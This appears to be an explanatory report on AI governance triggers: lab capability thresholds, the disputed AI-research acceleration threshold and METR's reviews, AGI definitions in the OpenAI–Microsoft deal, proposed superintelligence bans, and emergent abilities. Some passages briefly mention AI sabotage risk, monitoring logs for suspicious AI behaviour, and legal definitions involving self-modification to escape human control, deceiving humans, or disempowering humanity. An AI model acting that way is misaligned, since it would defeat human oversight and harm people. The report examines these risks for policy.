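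Each average had a margin of error of 13 percentage points, so Claude could have improved the plans by a factor of only 1.3 (if the true figures were 38% and 50%) or more than six (if they were 12% and 76%). Even an exact ratio would not settle whether the help was "significant", because having a good plan is not the same as having a weapon, and no score marks the point at which a novice becomes dangerous. Experts had to weigh this trial alongside other tests.

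Anthropic's rule for uncertain cases largely determined which safeguards Opus 4 received. Under the May 2025 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic could release a model with the ordinary ASL-2 safeguards only if the model's capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. Otherwise the model needed ASL-3 safeguards and a further assessment to confirm that these were enough. Anthropic said it had not established that Opus 4 had passed the threshold, but it applied ASL-3 because it could no longer rule this out as it had for every earlier model. It did rule out the need for the next level up for Opus 4, and it released a smaller model, Claude Sonnet 4, under ASL-2 on the same day.

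Some of the new safeguards were meant to prevent misuse of the model. They included classifiers, which are AI systems that check questions and answers for dangerous content, and rewards for people who reported ways around them. Other safeguards made the model's parameters harder to steal. Eight days before the release, Anthropic had narrowed the security standard so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. Anthropic called this a minor revision. It reasoned that the danger at this level came from many people using an unguarded model, which they were more likely to get through a jailbreak than through theft. The argument is reasonable, but the timing was awkward because Anthropic relaxed the standard shortly before it had to meet it.

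Simpler tests are noisy too. Suppose Larch's maker gives Larch 50 virology problems and treats a score of 80% or higher as the sign of a dangerous model. If Larch would get 80% of such problems right in the long run, it will still score below 80% on about two in five of these tests by chance.

Weak elicitation makes a model look less capable than it is. If Larch solves a problem on 30% of its attempts, it will solve it at least once in ten attempts about 97% of the time (1 − 0.7^10). A tester who allows only one attempt will underestimate what Larch can do for a patient attacker who can tell which answer works. In October 2024 Anthropic admitted that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as taking the best of several attempts or having the model reason step by step. It thought the risk of a large underestimate was low.

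A company can allow for both problems by acting at a lower score. If Larch's maker acts at 60% instead of 80%, it will almost never miss a model whose true rate is 80%. But it will also apply safeguards about four times in five to a model whose true rate is 65%. Anthropic's first policy set its safety margin in compute, so that tests would detect the danger while a model still had only a sixth of the compute needed to reach the threshold. The company could not predict capabilities well enough to do this with confidence, and in October 2024 it replaced the fixed margin with informal estimates.

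In August 2026, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical capability in cybersecurity for Astra, a forthcoming model. It based this conclusion on expert assessments and the results of a few days of internal tests, as described in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

### Anthropic's research threshold

By February 2026, Anthropic was also finding it hard to rule out that its models had reached its threshold for AI research. The threshold then in force covered models that could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher. Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 did not reach it, but conceded that this decision relied on assessments "more subjective than we would like". It still published a report on the model's potential for sabotage.

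Anthropic then reworded the threshold in February, April and July. In the February version, the threshold was whether AI could compress two years of progress into one. In April, Anthropic clarified that it meant progress in what models can do, not in how much researchers get done. In July, it added that the threshold would not be met if overall progress was steady or slowing, even if progress would have been far slower without AI. Anthropic admits in the list of changes that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

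In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic publicly stated that the acceleration was less than a factor of 2. METR, which had access to a private version, calculated that the figures for one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic also wrote in the private version that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". The public statement was consistent with METR's calculation, but readers could not tell how close the figure was to 2.

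METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the mid-July models posed a low catastrophic risk, but considers it plausible that these models had already crossed the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, adds that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking they had not.

METR also spent 11 weeks investigating the acceleration, using internal data and interviews with about 15 employees. Its main measure was Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Brinsa reports that scores rose about 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as they had since March 2024, with an interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Under other assumptions about how hard the benchmark tasks are, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these assumptions fitted the data about equally well. *AI Is Speeding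 Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that including other companies' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. A threshold of 2 falls well inside both ranges, so the benchmark scores alone don't show whether Anthropic has crossed it.

Most of the METR team nevertheless judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. They relied partly on evidence they could not publish, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of what the team found most informative. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, concluded from the public version of the assessment that the threshold had probably been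 crossed already.

Cotra's calculations also help explain why Anthropic's April clarification mattered. Progress depends on compute as well as on better methods, so for AI to double overall progress, methods must improve perhaps two to three times as fast. Finding better methods takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. In a simple model where these matter equally,

rate of discovery ∝ √(labour × experimental compute)

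To triple the rate of progress without more compute, a company would need 3² = 9 times as much labour. Cotra's range is 4 to 9 times at the start of the acceleration, and perhaps 10 by now, because researchers use up the easiest ideas first. The estimate depends on several assumptions, but a company would clearly double its productivity much sooner than it would double its rate of progress, so it would reach a threshold based on productivity first.

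To sell shares to the public, Anthropic had to describe its risks to investors in a document called an S-1. Zinner compares three versions. On 26 October, Anthropic warned that it might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On 2 November, it added that this had occurred before, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November, it said that it had now met the threshold, based on its general pace of improvement and the models it expected to build, not on what it had observed in current models. A day earlier, in the system card for its new model Claude Mythos 5.2, it had said that it did not think this model met the threshold, though it was uncertain. Both statements can be true, because the system card assessed a single model while the S-1 described a trend.

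Acting on expectations makes sense for this danger because the research that speeds up progress is over by the time benchmark scores reveal the change. But outsiders cannot check a forecast they haven't seen, and METR was unable to publish Anthropic's forecasts for future models. The filing does not specify which models Anthropic had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when.

It's also unclear how much the determination changed. Anthropic's plans for this threshold include ambitious security projects, more thorough alignment tests, and logs of critical AI development, which AI systems search for suspicious behaviour by people or other AI systems. It had already launched the security projects by April, and in November it was still "evaluating the implications" of meeting the threshold. The policy guarantees an outside review of a heavily redacted risk report if the report covers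 a model that crosses the threshold. Whether a forecast about future models meets that condition is open to interpretation, and the policy leaves that decision to Anthropic's own staff.

### Why levels describe capabilities instead of risks

A capability level is meant to mark the point at which a model becomes too risky to release without more safeguards. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) suggest making this reasoning explicit by using a risk threshold, which is a limit on the probability of harm combined with its severity, such as a number of expected deaths per year. A company could first decide how much risk is acceptable and then work out which capabilities would push the risk above that limit.

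Suppose Larch's maker will accept at most 10 expected deaths a year from biological attacks that its model makes possible. It estimates that 20 people a year will try to use Larch for such an attack, and that a successful attack would kill 10,000 people. If *p* is the amount by which Larch increases each person's chance of success, then

20 × *p* × 10,000 ≤ 10

so *p* can be at most 0.00005, or 1 in 20,000. The company would then set its biology level at the test result that it thinks corresponds to this figure, and use the same calculation to decide how much its safeguards have to reduce the risk.

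This makes the value judgement explicit. Critics can object that 10 expected deaths are too many, whereas it's hard to argue with the word "significantly". It also lets a company compare different dangers on one scale. But the inputs are guesses. If 200 people try instead of 20, and an attack kills 100,000 people instead of 10,000, the same *p* gives 1,000 expected deaths instead of 10. Nobody has good data on how many people want to commit such attacks, and watching a few dozen volunteers write plans can't measure a probability of 1 in 20,000.

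Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung recommend that companies use risk thresholds to help set capability levels, but rely mainly on the capability levels when making decisions about particular models. Companies have mostly adopted capability levels without risk thresholds. OpenAI, for example, states how severe a harm must be, but not how probable. Companies may be reluctant to publish the number of deaths they consider acceptable.

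A drawback of choosing levels in advance is that a danger nobody has thought of has no level, and so no safeguards attached to it. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objects that the framework applies only to specific dangers that OpenAI has named and can measure. An estimate of total risk could include an allowance for unforeseen dangers, although any figure would be little better than a guess.

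### Who decides?

Capability levels deal with Larch and Alder much better than compute thresholds do. Alder, the pathogen specialist, would reach a level for biological weapons despite its modest training run, while a harmless Larch would not. A company that finds a biological risk can also target its safeguards by blocking biological questions without restricting the rest of the model. This assumes that Alder's maker has a framework, which California doesn't require from a company so far below its compute threshold.

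The main objection is that the developer writes the levels, tests its own models against them, judges the results and can change the levels. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, co-founder Sam McCandlish, make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate, and the board approves changes to the policy. All of these people have a stake in the company's success, and the wording leaves them a lot of room for interpretation. For instance, critics and OpenAI disagreed about which safeguards the company's own framework required for its model GPT-5.3-Codex.

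METR (2026), an outside reviewer, concluded that the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how staff used its models. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because of its sample size, its question framing and the difficulty of getting accurate answers to such surveys. METR also thought Anthropic's argument did not account for the possibility of AI speeding up research substantially before fully automating it.

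Defenders of the system can reply that only the company has its unreleased models, that often only its staff know how to get the best out of them, and that METR was able to publish its criticisms. Anthropic's policy bars reviewers with a financial interest in the company and requires the company to show unredacted risk reports to at least 200 employees. Since April 2026, its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body separate from the board, has had to approve the choice of reviewers and has been able to request a review. But Anthropic decided what METR could publish about the acceleration. McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could help other laboratories go faster. That may well be true, but the redactions mean the public has to trust METR's judgement in place of Anthropic's.

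Anthropic says in its policy that it would probably be best for third parties to decide which developers must make a case for safety and whether the case is good enough. It therefore doesn't defend self-judgement as a permanent arrangement, and its disagreement with critics is mostly about what to do until such bodies exist and how hard to push for them.

Companies have sometimes declared a threshold met, or applied its safeguards, before they had proof that a model met it. Anthropic did so with Opus 4 and again in November 2026. This is some evidence of good faith, but Anthropic had little to lose in either case. The ASL-3 safeguards were ready when Opus 4 was, and by November 2026 meeting the research threshold no longer committed Anthropic to pause if its safeguards fell short. A company has a much stronger reason to decide that a model falls below a threshold when the safeguards aren't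 ready and a competitor is about to release something better.

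## Can AGI or superintelligence be defined well enough to trigger a legal duty?

A company's capability level usually describes one danger, such as help with biological weapons. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) and superintelligence are much broader stages, and the two that people outside the field are most likely to have heard of. The compute laws in Europe, South Korea and the American states don't use either as a trigger. But a contract between OpenAI and Microsoft depended on AGI for years, and an American bill of September 2026 would make building superintelligence a crime. Both need a definition that somebody can apply to a real system.

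### Four kinds of definition

| Definition of AGI | What a court would have to find | When it could find this |
|---|---|---|
| Performance against people | How the system compares with skilled adults on a fair list of tasks | Once the model is ready to test |
| Economic substitution | That AI does most valuable work better than people do | After employers have tried it widely |
| Profit | How much money the system has made or could make | After years of sales, or earlier from a forecast |
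| Psychometric score | Results on tests of ten mental abilities | Once the model is ready to test |

The best-known definition of the first kind is "Levels of AGI", by Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, which ranks systems by how well they perform and how general they are. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) summarises the upper levels: a "Competent" general system matches the median skilled adult on most tasks, an "Expert" one reaches the 90th percentile, a "Virtuoso" one reaches the 99th, and a "Superhuman" one outperforms everyone. On this scale, the systems of about 2024 were only "Emerging" AGI.

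Suppose a court has to decide whether Larch, the imaginary language model, is Competent. Larch matches the median skilled adult on 60 of 100 office tasks, a majority, so it qualifies. The other side then adds 30 tasks involving video and long projects, and Larch fails them all. It now passes 60 of 130, or 46%, and no longer qualifies, although the model hasn't changed. The court also needs to know how well skilled adults do each task, which nobody has measured for most tasks. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), which builds on the levels, concludes that existing tests don't cover the full breadth of human cognition and lack robust comparisons with people.

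OpenAI's 2018 charter defined AGI in economic terms, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". In *AGI is not a milestone*, a May 2025 essay in AI Snake Oil, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object that this describes the state of the world and not a property of an AI system, so testing for it in a laboratory is a category error. For example, however capable an AI is, whether it can outperform a medical researcher depends partly on whether society and the law let it run large experiments on people.

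The word "valuable" causes another problem, because automation changes what work is worth. Suppose people do $100 billion worth of work a year, and AI becomes better than them at tasks worth $60 billion. It outperforms people at 60% of valuable work, so it counts as AGI. Once AI takes over those tasks, competition cuts their price by 90%, to $6 billion, while the remaining work is still worth $40 billion. AI now outperforms people at only 6/46, or 13%, of work by value, so it no longer counts as AGI. A regulator could avoid this by using prices from a fixed year, as statisticians do when they adjust for inflation, but the list of jobs would then become outdated.

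A profit figure is much easier for a court to apply, since accountants already measure profit. But profit is a poor measure of what an AI can do. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, point out that narrow technologies such as the iPhone can generate billions in value without being generally intelligent. A profit test could also miss systems that are generally intelligent. Two companies with equally brilliant systems might never make enough profit to qualify if they started a price war, and a charity that gave its system away would not qualify either.

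### A score out of 100

Hendrycks and colleagues offer the most precise of the four definitions. They define AGI as AI whose thinking is at least as versatile and skilled as that of a well-educated adult. They turn this into a score using Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from over a century of statistical work on tests of mental ability. The theory divides intelligence into broad abilities, each made up of narrower ones. The framework uses ten broad abilities, each worth up to 10 percentage points, and a score of 100% means AGI.

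| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

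Both models are now old, but their scores illustrate the difficulty. GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics and none for storing long-term memories, which includes recalling the main conflict in a film the user showed it the previous weekend.

Suppose a later system gets full marks in nine abilities but has no long-term memory storage. It would score 90% (9 × 10 + 0). A second system that gets 9 out of 10 in all ten abilities would also score 90% (10 × 9). A law with a 90% threshold would treat the two as equally general, even though the first could not learn from yesterday's mistakes.

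The total is an ordinary average, so a strength in one ability can make up for a weakness in another. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects that a system with 90% on speed still earns nine points towards AGI for it even if it can't retain anything new. An alternative is the geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root. A system with 90% on every ability would keep its 90%, but any system with a zero on one ability, including GPT-5, would fall to zero. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) also proposes replacing the ordinary average. The choice of method depends on whether "general" should mean good on the whole or without serious gaps, which people have to decide before they calculate anything.

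Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system scoring 90% overall with no memory storage would have a kind of amnesia. They call their equal weights one of many possible choices and recommend publishing the whole profile with the total. They also reserve the name AGI for a score of 100%, so neither of the two systems would qualify. That threshold would be odd in a law, though, because a system that was superhuman at everything else could go unregulated because it was slow at one speed test, drawing circles with a mouse.

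Graders also have a lot of discretion. The framework specifies tasks instead of a fixed set of questions, so that developers can't simply train on the answers, and Hendrycks and colleagues expect different people to make their own estimates. This is sensible for research, but a law would need an official grader, and a developer near the threshold would have a strong reason to dispute the grade.

Even a perfect measure of generality would miss some of the most dangerous systems. Hendrycks and colleagues list other kinds of AI that could arrive before or after AGI, including "Pandemic AI", which can engineer and produce pathogens capable of causing a pandemic. Alder, the imaginary pathogen specialist, might come close to having that ability while scoring very few points for general knowledge, hearing or vision.

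### The AGI clause between OpenAI and Microsoft

The fullest test of AGI as a binding trigger was OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft. Ars Technica's *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft* (2026) recounts that Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019 and received rights to its technology. OpenAI explained on its website that Microsoft's licence covered only pre-AGI technology, and that OpenAI's board would determine when it had reached AGI, using the charter's definition. In *Why there is no AGI*, natlikethat points out that the board could make this decision alone.

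The arrangement made sense for both sides in 2019. OpenAI was a nonprofit with a mission to make AGI benefit everyone, and it didn't want one investor to own the result. Microsoft got everything OpenAI made before AGI, which seemed a long way off. As the models improved, the clause became a threat to Microsoft, because OpenAI could end some of Microsoft's most valuable rights by interpreting a vague sentence.

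In December 2024, the press reported that OpenAI and Microsoft had agreed on a different definition in 2023. OpenAI would reach AGI when its systems were able to generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. OpenAI was losing billions of dollars a year at the time. The definition had almost nothing to do with intelligence, but it protected Microsoft, because OpenAI could hardly declare AGI before Microsoft had a good prospect of getting its money back. The word "able" left some room for argument, because a company can forecast profits long before it earns them.

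In October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft revised their agreement again. OpenAI could still declare AGI, but an independent panel of experts would have to verify the declaration. Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, even after AGI, so it would lose less from a declaration than before. But its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end when the panel verified AGI or in 2030, whichever came first. OpenAI would also stop owing Microsoft a share of its revenue once the panel verified AGI. In their announcement, the companies didn't name the panel's members or give a definition of AGI for them to apply.

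This version still gave the two companies opposite interests. Suppose OpenAI had revenue of $30 billion a year and owed Microsoft a fifth of it. Each year that passed before the panel confirmed that AGI had been reached would be worth $6 billion to Microsoft. OpenAI would want a loose definition of AGI and Microsoft a strict one, for reasons unrelated to safety or to what the system could do. A panel was clearly better than letting one side decide, but the experts would still have had to choose a definition, with billions of dollars depending on their choice.

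The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* reports that the companies removed their AGI clause in April 2026. The new terms, set out by OpenAI (2026), use fixed dates. Microsoft has a non-exclusive licence until 2032, and OpenAI's payments to Microsoft continue until 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", with a cap on the total. A declaration of AGI can therefore no longer stop the payments to Microsoft, while OpenAI gained the cap and the freedom to sell its products through any cloud provider.

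On 3 September 2026, OpenAI released its model Astra, and the company's president, Greg Brockman, said it could be powerful enough to qualify as AGI, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). A year earlier, such a remark might have started a dispute worth billions, but by September 2026 it had no contractual effect.

The clause's history is fairly strong evidence against using AGI as a legal trigger. These companies knew the technology better than almost any regulator, could afford excellent lawyers, and had seven years to find a definition they could accept. A regulator's one advantage over them would be that it wouldn't profit from the answer. But the developers arguing before it would, and they would have even more reason to insist on a strict definition if AGI brought a ban instead of a smaller payment.

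### Superintelligence in legislation

Researchers usually reserve "superintelligence" for AI well beyond AGI. Hendrycks and colleagues, following the philosopher Nick Bostrom, describe it as AI that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. Legislators have defined the term to include much less capable systems.

In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* in the U.S. Senate. Its definition covers systems that meet three conditions or could easily be modified to meet them. The first is that the system can work autonomously for long stretches in pursuit of broad objectives. The second is that it can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across most domains or tasks, which is close to what most people mean by AGI. The third is that it can potentially modify its own functions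 in ways that could plausibly get around human control. Because the third condition requires only that self-modification be possible and that a loss of control be plausible, a cautious official could apply it to a great many systems.

This vagueness does little harm, because the bill's duties apply to anyone who develops a system trained with more than 10^26 operations, whether or not the system is superintelligent. These developers must take part in a Department of Energy testing programme and hand over code, training data and model parameters on request. They may not deploy the system unless they comply, and the fine is at least $1 million a day. Superintelligence matters only to the programme's research, which would help Congress judge how likely it is and prepare options for responding, including nationalisation. If officials misjudge whether a system is superintelligent, Congress gets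 a bad report, but no developer is punished as a result.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025) welcomes the bill as an institutional foundation that would help the government keep up with AI, which seems a fair description of what the bill would do. The treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues has a similar structure, with superintelligence in its title and a limit of 10^24 FLOP on training.

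The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, relies much more heavily on the name. Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, reports that the bill defines superintelligence as a system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or one that can plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. The act would bar anyone from building or deploying such a system, and violations could bring up to 20 years in prison.

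The wording changed before the bill appeared. Sanders and Casar's earlier summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covered systems that "match or exceed" people across "a broad range" of domains or tasks. A system that equals people in 40 of 100 domains and beats them in none arguably meets the summary's definition, but it doesn't meet the bill's. American courts can strike down a criminal law that is too vague for ordinary people to know what it forbids, so a difference like this could decide whether a prosecution succeeds.

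The bill also has a compute trigger, which would immediately pause work on systems trained with 10^25 or more operations until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had staff and rules. The pause would cover Larch, at 1.1 × 10^25, but not Alder. Casar has highlighted a third trigger, a ban on systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). These include a system's ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify its own functions. The precursors are easier to test for than superintelligence, but they may be too common. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the traits the bill would ban.

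Hardly any part of these definitions can be checked before a system exists.

| Part of the definition | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| More than a set number of training operations | Yes, from the developer's plans | Yes |
| Works alone for long periods | Only as a forecast | Yes, on trial projects |
| Matches or beats people at most tasks | Only as a forecast | Partly, with an agreed list of tasks and human results |
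| Can modify its own functions | Only as a forecast | Partly, in a sealed test environment |
| Is easy to modify so that it has these abilities | No | Partly, since someone may find a new method later |
| Could carry out the disempowerment of humanity | No | Planning only, because a full test would be the disaster itself |

A ban on developing superintelligence has a serious weakness, because a developer could break it without meaning to and find out only when the model was ready to test. Laws against human cloning can forbid a particular procedure, such as placing a cloned embryo in a womb, so a scientist knows beforehand whether an experiment would be illegal. Superintelligence is an outcome, and no known procedure leads only to it. Sanders and Casar partly deal with this by requiring companies to submit plans before development, but officials reading the plan for Larch would see its compute,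 its data and what its developer hoped it would do, and would probably end up relying on the compute.

### Is a named stage any use to policy?

Narayanan and Kapoor think policy should not wait for AGI, however it is defined. They contrast it with the atomic bomb, which was a good milestone for the Manhattan Project because nobody could doubt that it had exploded and its effects were immediate. People can doubt whether a system is AGI. When OpenAI released its o3 model in 2025, some prominent commentators called it AGI and others saw a marginal improvement. AGI's economic effects would not be immediate either, because they depend on businesses learning to use the technology, which took decades for electricity and computers. A company's announcement that it has built AGI would therefore not help a government decide what to do next.

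Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish a system's capability from its power, which depends on what people allow it to do. A model capable of running a bank poses different dangers once it is actually running one. On this view, regulators should focus on how people deploy AI rather than search for a critical level of ability after which humans lose control.

The argument is convincing for rules about jobs or taxes, where the harm would come from widespread use. It is weaker for a danger like Alder, because a single user with a pathogen could do terrible damage even if no business adopted AI. Narayanan and Kapoor also accept that AI might improve itself without limit, which could cause some sudden changes, and they want early warning systems for this. They add that definitions of AGI don't capture this possibility, since a system could be AGI and still be far from improving itself, or be close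 to improving itself without being AGI. This is a good reason to give self-improvement its own trigger, as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have done in their safety policies.

Supporters of a named stage have mostly political and diplomatic reasons. Very few voters have an opinion about 10^25 FLOP, but many can say whether they want companies to build machines that outthink humanity. A March 2026 draft bill from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office (2026) quotes a call by AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, among others, for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence". *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) reports that current employees of leading AI companies have endorsed his later bill. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) describes bills against superintelligence in both the United States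 and the United Kingdom. Governments that could never agree on a numerical threshold might still agree on a stage described in words, and work out the threshold later.

Defenders can also point out that many legal categories lack sharp boundaries. Resistbot's petition *Support the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* attributes a version of this argument to the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who notes that laws often regulate categories whose boundaries need expert interpretation. Courts decide whether a defendant was insane or a company negligent, and those laws are still useful. The petition adds that by the time anyone can prove a system is superintelligent, it may be too late to act. That is a good argument for acting early, but it counts against using superintelligence itself as the trigger, because a court needs that proof before it can convict anyone.

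People can also use the same word for different things. In September 2026, President Trump told the UN General Assembly that he would call AI "superintelligence", because "artificial" makes it sound fake, and that whoever wins superintelligence wins. That same week, Sanders was urging him to agree with China's president on a ban on superintelligence. Trump meant the whole industry, while Sanders meant a machine he thought nobody should build. Two governments that understood the word this differently could sign a treaty and each believe that the other had broken it.

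The Chemical Weapons Convention handles a similar problem with both a broad category and specific lists. It forbids any toxic chemical intended as a weapon, including those nobody has invented yet, and it lists particular chemicals that governments must declare and inspectors can look for. Negotiators of a superintelligence treaty could likewise combine a prohibition in words with a compute limit for inspectors to check. The chemical lists were easier to write, though, because a chemist can show that a particular substance is a step towards nerve gas. Nobody can yet show that a particular training run is a step towards superintelligence, so a compute limit low enough to be safe would probably forbid Larch even if it were harmless.

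## Do AI capabilities arrive in steps?

If AI capabilities appear suddenly, a named stage might mark a change that exists independently of the law, as the freezing point of water does, and regulators should try to find out where it is. If capabilities grow smoothly, every stage is a line that people draw, like the legal age of adulthood, and regulators can put it wherever it is most useful. Sudden changes would also give regulators less warning, because tests of current models would be of little use for predicting what later models can do.

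### Emergent abilities

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) popularized the idea that abilities jump. In the paper, an ability is emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. The paper collects dozens of examples from other researchers' tests. On short arithmetic problems, OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero until training compute reached about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, when their scores rose sharply. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, models trained with about 10^22 FLOP did no better than guessing, while models trained with 30 to 50 times as much compute did far better.

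Experts sometimes misread the flat part of these curves. GPT-3 failed a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, and its developers suggested that the model's basic design might be the cause. Google's PaLM later passed with a similar design and about eight times as much compute.

Even if all these jumps were real, no single compute threshold would capture them. The abilities that Wei and colleagues list appeared at compute levels from 9 × 10^19 to 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP. Google's LaMDA models needed about five times as much compute as GPT-3 to make the same jump in arithmetic, and better training data could reduce the compute needed for any ability.

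In the best-known reply, *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that many of the jumps came from how researchers scored the answers. Suppose a task has ten steps, a model gets each one right independently with probability *p*, and the grader gives credit only if all ten are right. The model then earns credit with probability *p*^10.

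| Accuracy on each step | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Share of tasks finished** | 0.001 | 0.11 | 0.35 | 0.60 | 0.90 |

If a task requires ten correct steps and errors are independent, a fairly modest improvement in a model's accuracy on each step, from 0.80 to 0.95, lets it complete more than five times as many tasks. A model with an accuracy of 0.50 has a 91% chance of scoring zero on a test of 100 such tasks, so it seems to have no ability even though it gets half the steps right.

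Schaeffer and colleagues tested whether capabilities arrive in steps by having four GPT-3 models multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit ones. Accuracy jumped with model size when an answer had to be entirely right, but performance improved smoothly when they scored the same answers by how many tokens were wrong. With more test problems, even the smallest model scored above chance. In BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two all-or-nothing scoring methods.

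Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't prove every jump is an illusion, and that their formula falsely assumes mistakes are independent. Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of the objection. They pointed out that jumps also occur on multiple-choice tests, where a model gives only one answer and doesn't have to get a series of steps right. But multiple-choice scoring is all-or-nothing too. A model that raises its probability for the right option from 10% to 24% gets no credit if it still gives another option a higher probability. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave LaMDA credit for such improvements, its jumps on several of these tests disappeared.

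### When only the finished task matters

A regulator may not care whether a jump in a model's score comes from the scoring method. A burglar who must get through ten locks to reach a vault can't steal anything from it until he can open all ten. When harm depends on finishing the task, an all-or-nothing score measures the right thing, even if it gives a misleading picture of how the skill developed.

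In computer hacking, a moderate improvement in average performance can make the difference between failing and completing an attack. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, published by the British government's AI Security Institute in April 2026, describes a 32-step simulated attack on a company network that would take a person about 20 hours. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 completed 16 steps on average and never finished. The newer Claude Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps, about two fifths more, and finished the attack in 3 of 10 attempts, taking over the whole network.

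Some of the jump from none to three could be luck, though, because there were only ten attempts. If Opus 4.6 had a one-in-ten chance of finishing each attempt, it would still fail all ten about 35% of the time. The simulated network also had no defenders. Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached the institute's limit on computation per attempt, so a higher limit might have let it finish more often without any change in the model.

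### Jumps that better scoring does not remove

Some abilities do seem to have a definite starting point. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained more than 30 models of different sizes on the same mixture of English and Chinese text and gave them 12 tests. On eight of these, scores rose steadily as pretraining loss fell. On the other four, made up of exam questions and mathematical word problems, models of every size did no better than chance until their loss fell to about 2.2. For the exam questions, the probability that models gave to the right answer also stayed flat until that point, which Schaeffer and colleagues' explanation would not predict.

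After that point, scores climbed gradually, so regulators have a natural point at which to start monitoring an ability but no natural point at which to declare it dangerous. The figure of 2.2 applies only to that text and that way of dividing it into tokens. *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants a Speed Limit on AI* (Faisal, 2026) reports Pachocki's claim that major hacking and mathematical abilities began to emerge below a loss of about 0.8, but that figure is on a different scale.

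Chance can also produce jumps. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of small models of various sizes. Models of the same size differed only in their random starting values. They were taught to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the models fell into two groups, one that had mostly learnt to add the longer numbers and one that mostly had not, with few in between. The share of successful models generally rose gradually with size. But someone who trained just one model at each size, as companies usually do, could see a sudden jump or a smooth rise depending on luck.

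The two groups remained when Zhao and colleagues used a continuous score. Similarly, when they partly reset a language model with half a billion parameters and retrained it 80 times, some copies learnt to give valid answers to multiple-choice questions and others almost never gave one. A model three times larger learnt reliably. If large models behave like this, a company could train Larch twice with the same compute and get a dangerous ability only once. Repeating a large training run dozens of times would cost too much, so it is hard to know how often this happens.

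### Forecasting an ability before it appears

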